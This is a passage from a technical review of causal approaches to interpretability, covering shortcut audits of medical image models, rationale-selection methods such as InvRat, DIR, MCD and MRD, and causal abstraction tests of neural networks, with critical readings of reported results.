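2. For each word, a regression finds the direction in the examined model's internal activations that best predicts these scores.
3. The method measures how much a small step in this direction changes the probability of an answer such as "malignant".
4. It repeats the procedure on resampled images and keeps the words with a statistically significant effect.

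The researchers first tested the method on artificial images, where they could measure the true effect of each feature. For six of eight pairs of features, such as squares and circles, the scores had a correlation above 0.6 with the true effects. The method failed for the other two pairs, which concerned an object's position, but heatmaps work well for that kind of feature.

In a harder test, a feature that had counted against the label in training was positively correlated with it in the images used for the audit. The method got the direction of the feature's effect right in 92% of cases. A method that used only correlations between features and outputs got it right in 18%, because its results reflected the correlation in the audit images rather than what the model had learned.

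In the next experiment, a small open model, OpenFlamingo-3B-Instruct, classified skin lesions as malignant or not. The top concepts included "tattoo" and "purpura", but the images that best matched these words showed blue and purple ink, not tattoos or purpura. Dermatologists often use such ink to mark a lesion for biopsy, so it accompanies suspicious lesions without being a sign of disease.

The scores also suggested that ink mattered for darker skin whether or not the prompt included worked examples, but for lighter skin only without them. To test this, Janizek and colleagues drew colored dots on computer-generated pictures of plain skin and ran the model again. The probability of "malignant" changed in exactly the predicted cases.

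Two further findings come from less controlled comparisons. A related model, OpenFlamingo-4B, gave lower probabilities of malignancy for pictures of faces and scalps than for pictures of plain skin, but the pictures were generated separately and may have differed in more than the body part. For chest X-rays, one of the top concepts was "wiring", and the matching images showed pacemaker wires and heart-monitor leads. The researchers call this an obvious shortcut because patients with such devices had already worried a doctor. But they did not add wires to any X-rays or remove them, so the model's reliance on wires remains a hypothesis.

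## Training a model to select the causal part of its input

Detecting a shortcut in a trained classifier does not stop the classifier from relying on it. Several research groups have tried to prevent this reliance by training classifiers to use only the task rationale, the part of the input that determines the correct label. Most of these classifiers follow the select-then-predict design of Lei and colleagues, in which the selected part of the input also serves as an explanation.

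### Selecting, then predicting

One network, the selector, reads the whole input X, keeps some of its words as the selection Z and drops the rest. The other, the predictor, sees only Z. Apart from the penalties on long or scattered selections, training the two to predict the label Y amounts to looking for the Z that maximizes

I(Y; Z) = H(Y) − H(Y | Z).

H(Y) is the entropy of the label, its average uncertainty in bits, and H(Y | Z) is the uncertainty that remains once Z is known. The maximum mutual information (MMI) criterion selects the Z that maximizes the difference, H(Y) − H(Y | Z).

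Dropped words can still affect the prediction, although hiding them from the predictor is often presented as a guarantee that they can't. The selector takes the full text as input, so its choice of which words to keep can carry information about the words it drops. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *D-Separation for Causal Self-Explanation*, describe a selector that keeps a dash in every negative review and drops it in every positive one, so that the predictor only has to check for a dash. In one test, they deliberately started training from a selector biased toward such codes. The standard model still predicted 87.6% of ratings for a beer's palate (how it feels in the mouth) correctly, but its selections had an F1 score of only 8.8 out of 100 against the words that human annotators had marked. F1 combines the share of selected words that annotators marked with the share of marked words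 that the model selected.

### Why the most informative part may be a confounded pattern

Chang, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Invariant Rationalization*, illustrate the main weakness of MMI with a review that rates a beer's smell. They divide the text into three binary variables:

- X₁, the comments on smell, which determine the smell rating with 90% reliability;
- X₂, the overall verdict, which the smell rating influences;
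- X₃, the comments on palate, which have no direct link to the rating but are correlated with X₁ and X₂.

The probabilities are chosen so that each variable alone predicts the rating correctly 90% of the time. As a result, MMI does not favor the comments on smell.

Training can also go wrong when the cause is the best predictor. In a numerical version of the beer-brand example by Liu, Wang and colleagues, comments on smell predict the smell rating 90% of the time, and comments on taste predict it 75.6% of the time. MMI should favor smell, but training improves the two networks in small steps. If the predictor learns to use taste comments early on, training then rewards the selector for continuing to supply them, and the two networks can get stuck relying on taste.

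### Invariant rationalization

Chang and colleagues use the environment E to tell the variables apart. Suppose that a second environment differs only in that good comments on smell are more common, with P(X₁ = 1) rising from 0.5 to 0.6. X₁ still predicts the rating with 90% reliability. For X₂, the reliability changes to 92.6% when the verdict is good and 86.7% when it is bad, and X₃ changes in a similar way. They therefore require that the environment carry no further information about the label for someone who knows the selection:

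H(Y | Z, E) = H(Y | Z).

Their method, InvRat, enforces this condition with three networks. A selector produces Z, one predictor sees only Z, and another sees Z and the environment. Each predictor minimizes its own prediction error, which we can write as L for the predictor without the environment and L_E for the one with it. The selector minimizes

L + λ · max(0, L − L_E),

where λ sets the weight of the penalty. If knowing the environment helps, L_E is smaller than L and the selector pays for the difference. With sufficiently powerful predictors, the two errors reach H(Y | Z) and H(Y | Z, E).

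In the two-source example, 80% of watermarked photos show dogs, so a watermark leaves H(0.8) = 0.72 bits of uncertainty about the label. Within each source, the watermark is independent of the animal. Dogs appear in 90% of photos from one source and 10% from the other, so knowing the source as well reduces the uncertainty to 0.47 bits. The two entropies differ, so the watermark fails the condition. The shape determines the label, so both of its entropies are 0 and it meets the condition.

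The result depends on how the environments divide the data. If each environment were a random half of the pooled photos, both entropies for the watermark would be 0.72 bits, and the watermark would pass the condition. The result also depends on the direction of causation. In the earlier variant, where the label is the animal's species and 10% of animals look like the other species, the shape leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty about the label when the source is unknown and 0.26 bits when it is known. The shape therefore fails the condition along with the watermark. Chang and colleagues rule this case out by assuming that the environment affects the label only through the causal part of the input.

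"Invariant Rationalization" proves that, under its assumptions, selecting X₁ minimizes the error in the worst possible new environment. The researchers tested their method, InvRat, on movie reviews by adding a comma or a period to the beginning of each sentence. The punctuation matched the review's rating 90% and 70% of the time in the two training environments, but only 10% or 30% of the time in the test data. The standard model selected the added punctuation in 78% of test reviews and was 72% accurate, while InvRat never selected it and was 87% accurate. The test favored InvRat because the researchers had built the environments to differ in exactly the pattern that the method had to reject.

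The beer reviews were grouped into environments by how well their other ratings predicted the target rating. The table shows results for selections of 20 words. "3Player" is an earlier method that trains a third network to predict the label from the dropped words, which pushes the selector to keep all the useful words.

| | Appearance: accuracy / F1 | Aroma: accuracy / F1 | Palate: accuracy / F1 |
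| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard model | 77.7 / 12.3 | 78.9 / 34.3 | 77.1 / 21.6 |
| 3Player | 82.6 / 14.5 | 83.0 / 35.8 | 79.8 / 22.6 |
| InvRat | 81.3 / 53.5 | 81.9 / 42.6 | 80.5 / 48.0 |

The accuracies are close, but InvRat's selections match the annotators' much better. People shown only the selected words were also best at guessing which aspect the model was rating when the words came from InvRat. However, someone has to supply the method with useful environments. Here that required ratings for the other aspects, which many datasets lack.

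### Swapping the rest of the input

Wu and colleagues, in their work on invariant rationales, create artificial environments instead of collecting them. Their method, DIR (discovering invariant rationales), works on inputs made of nodes and edges, such as the motifs attached to trees, ladders or wheels described earlier. It has four steps:

1. A network scores every edge and selects a fixed share, for example 40%, as the candidate for the causal part.
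2. The method stores the remainders of all training inputs and pairs each candidate with remainders from other inputs. Each choice of remainder s stands for an intervention do(S = s).
3. One classifier predicts the label from the candidate and another predicts it from the remainder. The method combines their outputs into a joint prediction.
4. Training minimizes the average error over the interventions plus λ times the variance of the error between interventions.

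The variance term penalizes a candidate that works well with some remainders and badly with others. After training, the model predicts from the candidate alone.

In the training data, each motif appears with its matching base with probability b, which is ⅓ in the balanced version. In the test data, motifs and bases are independent, and guessing would be right 33% of the time. The last two rows show how many of the five top-ranked edges belong to the motif.

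| | Balanced | b = 0.5 | b = 0.7 | b = 0.9 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy, ordinary training | 43.0% | 39.7% | 38.9% | 33.6% |
| Accuracy, best rival method | 45.2% | 44.3% | 40.5% | 35.1% |
| Accuracy, DIR without the variance term | 45.9% | 43.8% | 42.7% | 37.1% |
| Accuracy, DIR | 47.0% | 45.5% | 43.4% | 39.9% |
| Motif edges in the top five, best rival | 21.5% | 20.7% | 21.2% | 14.8% |
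| Motif edges in the top five, DIR | 25.7% | 25.5% | 24.7% | 19.2% |

DIR's lead in accuracy over the best competing method grows from under 2 points to almost 5 as the bias increases. Wu and colleagues write that its lead in finding the motif also grows, but the gap in their figures is roughly constant at 4 to 5 points. Much of the improvement over ordinary training comes from swapping alone, and the variance term adds 1.6 points on average. DIR also beat ordinary training on three real datasets, by 1 to 8 points.

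About three quarters of the edges that DIR ranks highest are not part of the motif, so the remainders probably often contain pieces of it. Swapping such a remainder changes part of the motif as well as the base. Training is therefore circular, because DIR needs a good split to create the useful interventions from which it learns to split.

### How the gains depend on the strength of confounding

In *Rethinking Causal Relationships Learning in Graph Neural Networks*, Gao, Yao and colleagues (2023) tested DIR and similar methods on a more varied artificial dataset. A misleading pattern accompanied the causal one with probability P in the training data, but the two were unrelated in the test data. The table shows the accuracy of ordinary training and the change in percentage points with two causal methods. DISC also separates each input into a causal and a non-causal part.

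| P | 5% | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% | 100% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary training | 34.2% | 28.9% | 25.9% | 24.4% | 23.2% | 22.6% |
| Change with DIR | +4.3 | +3.8 | +1.2 | +2.4 | +1.5 | −1.9 |
| Change with DISC | +7.0 | +11.1 | +11.1 | +10.7 | +10.4 | +1.0 |

DIR helped most when confounding was weak, the opposite of what one would hope. Without any confounding, its effect ranged from −1.5 to +2.6 points, depending on the amount of noise. Gao and colleagues conclude that each method makes assumptions about how the misleading pattern relates to the causal one, and works only where these hold. DISC dropped sharply at 100% because the training data contain too little information to separate the two patterns when the misleading one always accompanies the causal one.

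The paper proposes adding a term to the training loss that reinforces features shared by inputs of the same class. This improved most methods, but the size of the gain is uncertain. For DIR at P = 20%, the paper reports an improvement from 23.6% to 31.3%, but its earlier comparison lists 32.6% for DIR alone at the same P.

Newer methods still divide the input in this way. In *Optimizing Graph Causal Classification Models*, Job, Tao and colleagues (2026) divide each node's features with a gate that can take any value between 0 and 1, and train the two parts to share as little information as possible. They report better results than existing models on six public datasets. But their final prediction uses both the causal and the "non-causal" part, so the causal part alone does not explain the output.

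### Selecting without environment labels

Liu, Wang and colleagues try to find the causal part without any environments, real or artificial. Their argument uses d-separation. If a direct cause of the label is outside the selection, a single arrow connects it to the label, and conditioning on other variables cannot block that path. A selection that d-separates the rest of the input from the label must therefore contain all the direct causes. The converse also holds if the label does not affect any part of the input. Under that assumption,

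Z d-separates the rest of the input from Y ⇔ Z contains every direct cause of Y in the input.

The theorem guarantees that the selection contains the causes, but the selection may also contain other parts of the input. Selecting the whole input would satisfy the theorem, so the length penalty is needed to remove the parts that aren't causes.

The minimum conditional dependence (MCD) criterion trains the selector to minimize the Kullback–Leibler divergence between P(Y | X), the label probabilities given the full input, and P(Y | Z), the label probabilities given only the selection. This divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another, and it is zero when the two are the same. To estimate it, the predictor learns to predict the label from both full texts and selections. The selector learns to make the two predictions agree.

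With exact probabilities, however, MCD has the same optimum as MMI. Averaged over the data, the divergence equals H(Y | Z) − H(Y | X). The selector cannot change H(Y | X), so minimizing the divergence means minimizing H(Y | Z), which is what MMI does. Any advantage of MCD must come from the training process. One plausible source is the predictor's training on full texts, which makes it harder for the selector to establish a code such as the dash. In the test with the biased selector, MCD had an F1 score of 63.1, while the standard model's score fell to 8.8.

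Liu, Deng and colleagues do change the target in the paper that asks whether MMI is necessary. Their maximum remaining discrepancy (MRD) criterion maximizes the divergence between P(Y | X) and P(Y | rest of the input), where the rest is what remains after removing the selection. The table compares the three criteria on the two-source photos, in bits.

| Selection | MMI: information in the selection (higher is better) | MCD: divergence after keeping only the selection (lower is better) | MRD: divergence after deleting the selection (higher is better) |
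| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Blank corner | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Watermark | 0.28 | 0.72 | 0 |
| Shape | 1 | 0 | 0.72 |

The first two columns always add up to 1 because they measure the same thing. Both scores improve when a selector moves from the blank corner to the watermark, where it may get stuck. MRD gives the watermark and the blank corner the same score, since deleting either one leaves the shape in the photo. It improves only when the selector picks the shape.

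Like other deletion tests, MRD handles redundant patterns poorly. If a dog's head and body are each enough to determine the label, selecting the head alone scores as badly as selecting the blank corner, and the score improves only when the selector picks both.

Both criteria also require that the label not affect the input. In the movie reviews of Chang and colleagues, the rating determined the added punctuation. Unless the review's text fully determines the rating, the punctuation adds information about the rating beyond what the text provides. MCD's criterion then favors selecting the punctuation, and MRD no longer treats it as noise. InvRat can reject it because the punctuation predicts the rating more reliably in some environments than in others.

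### How much the reported improvements mean

The next table shows F1 scores on beer reviews with strongly correlated ratings, when each method selects about 10% of the words. The standard model appears twice because Liu, Wang and colleagues took its scores from another paper, while Liu, Deng and colleagues ran it again.

| | Appearance | Aroma | Palate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard model, earlier figures | 23.6 | 37.6 | 24.0 |
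| Standard model, run again | 60.0 | 43.5 | 52.4 |
| InvRat, earlier figures | 36.2 | 40.1 | 39.5 |
| MCD | 63.9 | 65.8 | 53.1 |
| MRD | 65.7 | 68.1 | 63.5 |

Rerunning the standard model raised its appearance score by 36 points, far more than the differences between most methods. It now beats InvRat's earlier figures on all three aspects, although this comparison did not include a new run of InvRat. MCD's lead over the standard model shrinks to 4 points for appearance and less than 1 for palate. Its lead for aroma is larger, but the standard model's aroma score varied widely between runs (standard deviation 21.7). MRD has the best average in every column, and its 10-point lead for palate is the clearest evidence that changing the target helps.

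These experiments used small recurrent networks. On a version of the appearance data with less correlated ratings, replacing the small network with BERT, a larger pretrained language model, lowered the standard model's F1 from 72.3 to 14.7 and raised MCD's from 80.1 to 87.1. Liu, Wang and colleagues warn that results with pretrained models are very sensitive to training settings and that the reason is unclear. BERT is old and small by current standards, so these scores are weak evidence of how the methods would work with today's language models.

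### Rewarding words that are necessary and sufficient

*Towards Trustworthy Explanation* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2023) builds on Pearl's probabilities of causation. For each selected word j, it defines the conditional probability of necessity and sufficiency (CPNS) as the probability that the label would be y if the word were selected and would not be y if it were left out, with the text and the rest of the selection held fixed.

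Since nobody can observe both outcomes for the same text, calculating the CPNS requires assumptions. One is that the text contains everything that influences both the selection and the label. Another, monotonicity, is that leaving out a correctly selected word can never produce the right label where including it would not. The CPNS is then

P(y | selection) − P(y | selection without word j).

Without monotonicity, this difference is only a lower bound, and the bound is zero if the difference is negative. If the probability of a positive rating is 0.9 with the word "delicious" and 0.6 without it, the bound is 0.3. Training adds a reward for a high average of log(1 + CPNS) over the selected words, computed on a random sample of them because testing every word would be too slow. The method scales poorly to long texts for the same reason.

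Zhang and colleagues estimate both probabilities with the model's own predictor, which is a problem because a predictor that relies on a watermark changes its output when the watermark disappears. For f₂, the classifier that uses only the watermark, the estimated CPNS of the watermark would be 1, the highest possible value. The reward therefore favors words that the predictor depends on, and these cause the label only if the predictor has already learned the right relation.

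The experiments gave mixed results. On ordinary beer reviews, with BERT as the network, the method had higher F1 scores than the best rival for appearance (28.0 vs. 26.8), aroma (39.0 vs. 30.1) and palate (26.5 vs. 25.4). Zhang and colleagues then added a comma or period to the first sentence, and the choice between them matched the rating 80% of the time. This table shows how much of the added punctuation each model selected. In FR, the selector and predictor share one encoder.

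| | Aroma | Palate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Standard model | 97.4% | 55.7% |
| FR | 41.2% | 11.6% |
| InvRat | 40.3% | 7.2% |
| Zhang and colleagues' method | 37.9% | 3.0% |

All three alternatives greatly reduced the reliance on punctuation, but none eliminated it for aroma. InvRat's figure was 40.3%, whereas Chang and colleagues had found 0%, possibly because the punctuation was now equally reliable throughout the training data, so dividing the data into environments could not expose it. Although FR had the lowest estimated CPNS of the methods on ordinary reviews, it avoided the punctuation almost as well as the new method. This suggests that having a high CPNS is different from avoiding confounded patterns.

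### Applying environments to a trained model

Vlontzos, Papanastasiou and colleagues (2026), in *From Training to Deployment*, use environments to examine a model that someone has already trained. They choose one environment as a reference. For each other environment e and each feature j, they replace the feature's value with a random value from the reference environment and measure the average absolute change in the model's output, A_j(e). Their normalized sensitivity ratio is

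NSR_j = (variance of A_j(e) across environments) / (mean of A_j(e))².

The idea is that equipment, batches of samples or local habits make spurious features vary between environments, while the causes of the outcome keep the same distribution. Replacing a cause therefore has the same average effect in every environment, so its ratio is 0. The effect of replacing a spurious feature varies, which makes its ratio positive. Vlontzos and colleagues prove that the ratio separates causes from spurious features perfectly for linear models under a linear SCM, given at least three environments at unequal distances from the reference.

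They also work out when the ratio misfires:

- With two environments, or when all the others differ from the reference by the same amount, the ratio is 0 even for spurious features.
- For small shifts, it shrinks with the fourth power of the shift, so halving a small shift divides it by 16.
- For a feature that mixes a cause with a spurious pattern, it shrinks with the fourth power of the spurious share.
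- If the causes themselves are distributed differently in different environments, they get positive ratios and look spurious.

The last case occurs in the photo example if we add a third website, where half of the photos show dogs and half have a watermark, and use source A as the reference. For any linear classifier that uses both features, the ratio is then 0.059 for the shape and 0.048 for the watermark. The ratio would flag the shape as more spurious than the watermark, because the websites differ more in how often they show dogs than in how often they use watermarks.

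Vlontzos and colleagues describe the ratio as showing which features a model relies on causally and which spuriously. For a linear model, though, A_j(e) is the size of the feature's weight times the average distance between the feature's values in the two environments. The weight therefore cancels in the ratio, and the result depends only on the data. A model that barely uses a watermark gets the same result as one that uses nothing else. The ratio divides out the mean of A_j(e), which is the part that measures reliance.

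In simulations that met the assumptions, the ratio ranked every spurious feature above every causal one. On real data, it did little better than chance. For the bike rentals, 8 of 12 features were causes according to domain knowledge, so a random choice of seven would contain 67% causes on average. The best versions of the method reached 75%. One of the supposed causes, temperature, differed by 6 to 9 degrees between environments, which violates the method's assumption. For a dataset on wine quality, the method reached 50% to 57%, compared with 55% for a random choice.

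### What a selection explains

InvRat, DIR, MCD and MRD are all designed to find the task rationale, so a high F1 score does not show what another classifier uses, even one with the same accuracy. In Chang and colleagues' experiments, 3Player and InvRat predicted a beer's appearance about equally well from 20 words, but their F1 scores were 14.5 and 53.5, respectively. InvRat's highlights would therefore have been a misleading explanation of 3Player.

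Conversely, the added punctuation was a correct explanation of the standard model for movie reviews, which lost accuracy when the punctuation became misleading.

A selection gives only part of the model rationale, even for the model that produced it. The predictor may ignore some of the selected words, and the selector's choices may depend on words it drops. Testing the whole system requires changing dropped words and rerunning both networks.

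The same criteria can be applied to an existing classifier by using its predictions as Y in place of the labels. Chang and colleagues call Y the "model output" when they define MMI, although in their experiments Y is the reviewer's rating. If Y is the prediction of f₂, the watermark leaves no uncertainty about Y, whether or not the source is known, so it satisfies the invariance condition. The shape leaves 0.72 bits without the source and 0.54 bits with it, so it violates the condition. These results are the reverse of those for the true label, and they are correct for this model. The assumption that Y does not affect the input holds automatically, because a prediction cannot change the photo it is based on. Like back-door adjustment, however, these criteria fail if shape and watermark always occur together.

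## How far a trained model can be treated as a causal mechanism

Most of the methods so far treat a trained classifier as one arrow in a causal graph, from the input X to the prediction Ŷ. Researchers also describe the network itself as a causal model, by which they may mean any of three things: that its neurons and weights form an exact SCM of its own computation, that it has learned the mechanism that produces the label, or that its inner states correspond to variables people understand. The first claim is true but gives people very little information, and the second is usually false. Whether the third is true depends on the network, and this is harder to test than it first appears.

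### A network as a model of its own computation

Chattopadhyay and colleagues model a network as an SCM with one variable per neuron. The SCM is exact because its equations are the ones the program runs. To perform do(H = h), one sets neuron H to h during a run and lets the later layers compute as usual. No other equation changes, so autonomy, which can fail in real systems, holds by construction. For a deterministic network, Karimi treats the properties of the particular input, plus any outside randomness, as the noise variables.

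Anyone with access to a trained network can answer causal questions at all three of Pearl's levels by running it. They can easily run the same photo again with one neuron changed, whereas nobody can find out what would have happened to a particular patient without the treatment. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) contrasts networks with weather, brains and economies, whose small-scale variables nobody can measure or set with perfect precision.

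Geiger and colleagues also explain why knowing the low-level causal facts about a network is not enough. In an obvious sense we already know all of them, but a person cannot tell from a list of millions of weights whether the network relies on the watermark. Even a true statement at this level can mislead. In an example they take from the philosopher Stephen Yablo, a bird that has learned to peck at anything red pecks at a crimson target. Saying that the crimson caused the peck would be misleading, because the bird would have pecked at a scarlet target too. Similarly, the exact brightness of one pixel may be among the causes of a prediction, although any pale mark in that corner would have had the same effect.

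### A network as the mechanism behind the label

When an annotator labels photos by looking at the animal, the structural equation for the label is Y ← S. The classifier f₂ computes Ŷ = W. Using f₂ as the equation for the label would imply that adding a watermark to a photo of a cat changes its label to "dog", when in fact the watermark changes only the classifier's prediction.

A classifier with well-calibrated probabilities can still mispredict the effect of an intervention. Suppose a network sees only the watermark and gives "dog" a probability of 0.8 when it is present and 0.2 when it is absent. These probabilities are exactly right for the two-source data. But if someone stamps a watermark on every photo, half of the photos still show dogs, so P(Y = dog | do(W = 1)) is 0.5, while the network gives 0.8. A classifier with perfect accuracy can fail in the same way. If dogs and watermarks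 always occurred together, f₂ would make no mistakes on the original photos, but it would still misclassify a photo of a cat with a watermark stamped on it.

The classifier f₁ matches the annotator's mechanism because both depend only on the shape. A classifier cannot match the mechanism that produces the label when the label causes the features. For example, a disease causes the signs visible in an X-ray, so a function from X-rays to diagnoses cannot be the mechanism that produces the disease, however accurate it is.

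### Why a larger network does not help

Neural networks can approximate any function, but *The Causal-Neural Connection* (Xia, Lee and colleagues, 2021) shows why a network may not learn the right mechanism, however large it is and however much data it is trained on. The paper defines a neural causal model as an SCM in which a neural network computes each variable from its causes and from noise drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. Variables may share a noise source, which allows for unobserved confounders.

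Xia and colleagues prove that for every acyclic SCM whose variables take finitely many values, some neural causal model makes the same predictions at all three levels. They also prove that the limit Bareinboim and colleagues found for SCMs applies to neural causal models. For almost every SCM, a neural causal model can fit the observational data perfectly and still predict the effects of interventions incorrectly.

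Two models of the two-source photos illustrate the problem. Let W = 1 for a watermark and Y = 1 for the label "dog".

- **Shared noise.** Draw U uniformly between 0 and 1. W is 1 if U is below 0.5. Y is 1 if U is below 0.4 or between 0.5 and 0.6.
- **Direct effect.** W is a fair coin flip. Y copies W with probability 0.8 and otherwise takes the opposite value.

Both models reproduce the two-source proportions of dogs and cats with and without a watermark. But under do(W = 1), the probability of "dog" is 0.5 in the model with shared noise and 0.8 in the model with a direct effect. A large network can represent either model, and the observed photos provide no basis for choosing between them during training.

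An assumption about the graph can decide between them. Xia and colleagues provide an algorithm that checks whether a given causal diagram and the data are enough to determine an effect, and estimates the effect if they are. FADO's assumptions come instead from the choice of simulated training data.

The theorem limits what a network can learn about the world from observations. That limit doesn't apply when we study the network itself, because we can change its input, for example by adding a watermark to a photo, and see how the output changes.

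### Equally accurate networks that rely on different patterns

Accuracy on observed data also cannot show which pattern a network has learned. Khanzadeh, Platnick and colleagues (2026) demonstrate this in *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* with images of three handwritten digits. A digit counts as large if it is at least 5. The first digit selects the left of the other two if it is small and the right one if it is large. The label is 1 if the selected digit is large. In the observed images, large digits have reddish ink and small digits have greenish ink, so a rule based on hue labels every observed image the same way as a rule based on shape.

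Ordinary convolutional networks trained on 60,000 of these images made no errors on new images of the same kind. When the researchers edited a single digit, the networks disagreed with the shape rule 26% of the time, as often as the hue rule does, because they had learned the hue.

Khanzadeh and colleagues prove that no method can avoid this risk by learning from observations alone. Let R(P, P′) be the share of interventions on which models P and P′ give different answers. For any model Q that a learner might choose,

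R(Q, P) + R(Q, P′) ≥ R(P, P′),

because wherever P and P′ differ, Q must differ from at least one of them. If P and P′ both fit the data, Q is therefore wrong about at least half of R(P, P′) in one of the two cases. Here the rules disagree on 26% of edits, so every learner risks an error rate of at least 13%, however many images it sees. The remedy is data in which the patterns come apart. When one digit in ten had a random hue, the error on edits fell to 3% with enough training images.

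If the data cannot be changed, an auditor can intervene. Khanzadeh and colleagues propose a procedure for choosing the interventions:

1. List all candidate models that fit the observations.
2. Find the cheapest intervention on which two candidates disagree, and carry it out on the real system.
3. Discard the candidates that predicted the wrong result.
4. Repeat until no intervention below a chosen cost separates the remaining candidates.

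If the original list included the true candidate, every remaining candidate gives correct answers for all interventions below that size. In tests on 18 networks, the procedure needed an average of 13.6 edits per image. The total size of the edits, which depends on how far each one changes the hue or whether it swaps a digit, was 4.0, compared with 33.9 for random edits. The guarantee held in all 1,728 runs where the list included the true candidate. However, the networks were unusually easy to audit because each digit had its own subnetwork ending in a single unit.

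### Causal abstraction and interchange interventions

Mechanistic interpretability is the search for understandable algorithms inside trained networks. Causal abstraction provides a criterion for this search, under which a simple causal model describes a network if interventions on the simple model have the same effects as corresponding interventions on the network's internal states.

Geiger and colleagues use an example with four shapes in a row. The task is to answer "yes" if the first two shapes match and the last two match, or if neither pair matches. The obvious algorithm computes two intermediate variables, Y₁ for whether the first pair matches and Y₂ for whether the second pair matches, and answers "yes" if Y₁ = Y₂. A network could give all the right answers without computing anything like Y₁ or Y₂.

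An interchange intervention tests whether certain neurons hold Y₂. It needs two inputs, a base and a source:

1. Run the network on the source and record the values of these neurons.
2. Run the network on the base, but overwrite the same neurons with the recorded values.
3. Make the corresponding swap in the algorithm by taking Y₁ from the base and Y₂ from the source.
4. Check whether the network and the algorithm give the same answer.

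| | First pair equal? | Second pair equal? | Answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Base: pentagon, pentagon, triangle, square | yes | no | no |
| Source: square, pentagon, triangle, triangle | no | yes | no |
| Base with Y₂ from the source | yes | yes | yes |

The answer is "no" for both inputs but should be "yes" after the swap, so a network cannot pass this test by repeating its answer to either input. Geiger and colleagues hand-built a small network with four neurons for each comparison. Its output matched the algorithm's on all 81 possible inputs and after every such swap, including swaps that took Y₁ and Y₂ from two different sources.

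The same test could show how a photo classifier combines its evidence. Suppose we think a network computes f₃ = 0.5S + 0.5W and that certain neurons hold W. An unmarked dog and a watermarked cat would both score 0.5. If we copy those neurons' values from the run on the cat into the run on the dog, the dog's score should rise to 1. This test doesn't require editing any pixels, but it does require finding the neurons that hold W.

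A trained network usually spreads a variable over many neurons that also help represent other variables. Distributed alignment search therefore learns a rotation of a layer's values that puts the variable in a few of the new coordinates, then swaps those coordinates between inputs. Gradient descent adjusts the rotation to make the network's answers after a swap match the algorithm's as often as possible.

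Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps after which the network and the algorithm give the same answer. According to *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024), the algorithm is an exact abstraction of the network at 100% and an approximate one below that. Even a score of 100% covers only the inputs that researchers tested. Geiger and colleagues leave open which inputs to test and how to measure similarity, since safety-critical uses may require a closer match than others.

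### What a successful match establishes

Distributed alignment search learns the rotation from the swaps, so a match may be due partly to that learning and not only to the network. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove that if the rotation is replaced by an arbitrarily complicated invertible map, then under fairly weak assumptions every algorithm for a task is an abstraction of every network that solves it. The main assumptions are that each layer keeps enough information to identify the input, and that for every possible output, each layer has some state that leads to it. A complicated enough map can then send each swapped state to one that produces the answer the algorithm would have given.

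The theorem shows only that such a map exists, but Sutter and colleagues also learned such maps in practice. One test used sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the next word should be "Juana". The algorithm had one intermediate variable, which recorded the order of the names. The researchers matched this algorithm to Pythia language models with 31 to 410 million parameters, although the two smallest had not learned the task. With a non-linear map, the match was perfect even for models with random weights. They measured the match on sentences they had not used to fit the map, so ordinary held-out testing did not reveal the problem.

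Simpler maps were more informative. For the largest model, a linear map gave a near-perfect match only at the end of training, and its accuracy rose roughly in step with the model's performance. A close match under a linear map is therefore some evidence about the network, particularly if the same procedure fails on a copy with random weights.

Allowing only linear maps risks missing some features, because there is evidence that networks encode some of them non-linearly. Geiger and colleagues do not want to build linearity into the theory, since doing so may rule out meaningful structures. They treat the choice of variables as a hypothesis to test by experiment. But the results of Sutter and colleagues suggest that swaps alone cannot test it, because a sufficiently flexible map passes the test regardless of what the network does. Nobody has a principled rule for how complicated a map may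 be.

Even a match under a simple map doesn't show which variable the neurons represent. If every dog in the test photos has a watermark and no cat does, neurons that pass every swap test for "the animal's shape" also pass every swap test for "the watermark".

A simple model can predict a network's behavior correctly and still be wrong about its inner states. Khanzadeh and colleagues built three networks, each with a unit that appeared to represent the pointer digit, while a separate part of the network chose between the left and right digits. All the candidate models assumed that the unit made this choice. When the researchers edited only images, the procedure described the networks' behavior correctly. When they could also set the unit directly and the cost limit was higher, 97% of runs ended with a false guarantee. The procedure tests only interventions on which the candidates disagree,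 and they all agreed about this unit. Twenty random interventions exposed 69% of the false guarantees.

Some developers fix the variables during training so that they don't have to search for them. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues at Guide Labs, 2026) describes a language model with 8 billion parameters whose last stage before the output is a layer of named concepts. Each word's score is exactly the sum of the contributions that reach this stage, so the effect of changing a concept there is known. On benchmarks, the model came within about 10% of the average for similar-sized models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computation. However, most of the network comes before this layer, and some of the score does not pass through named concepts. Knowing how a unit affects the score also doesn't show whether it responds to the concept it is named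 after when that concept appears in the text.

### Does explanation require the true causal model?

Karimi argues that all these difficulties have one source, which is that explanations have a correct answer and the field mostly does not look for it. The correct answer is what the true SCM, M, predicts. His three groups of questions, about data, models and decisions, contain two questions each, and he proves two theorems about the six:

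- **Sufficiency.** Access to M is enough to answer all six questions accurately and completely, provided that M has no cycles, no unmeasured confounders and well-defined noise.
- **Necessity.** A model that differs from M in at least one equation or in the distribution of the noise gives a wrong answer to at least one of the six questions.

Sufficiency follows almost directly from the definitions. Karimi calls an answer accurate and complete if it exactly matches what M predicts, and an SCM determines the answers at all three levels.

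Necessity also requires assuming that any two different SCMs in the class give different answers to at least one of the six questions. If we assume this and define M's answers as correct, any other SCM in the class must answer at least one question incorrectly. Without the assumption, the theorem can fail. For example, if U is a fair coin flip, the equations Y ← U and Y ← 1 − U are different but give the same predictions about Y at all three levels.

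The theorem is also consistent with some questions requiring only part of M. For f₃, the effect of adding a watermark is 0.5 whether or not the two websites swap their watermarking practices, so someone who is completely wrong about where the photos come from can still measure it correctly. Karimi argues that M is needed to answer how a model turns inputs into outputs, citing hidden common causes of X and Y and the possibility that Y causes X. Both are real problems when Y is the label, but when Y is the output of a program we can run, we already know its equation.

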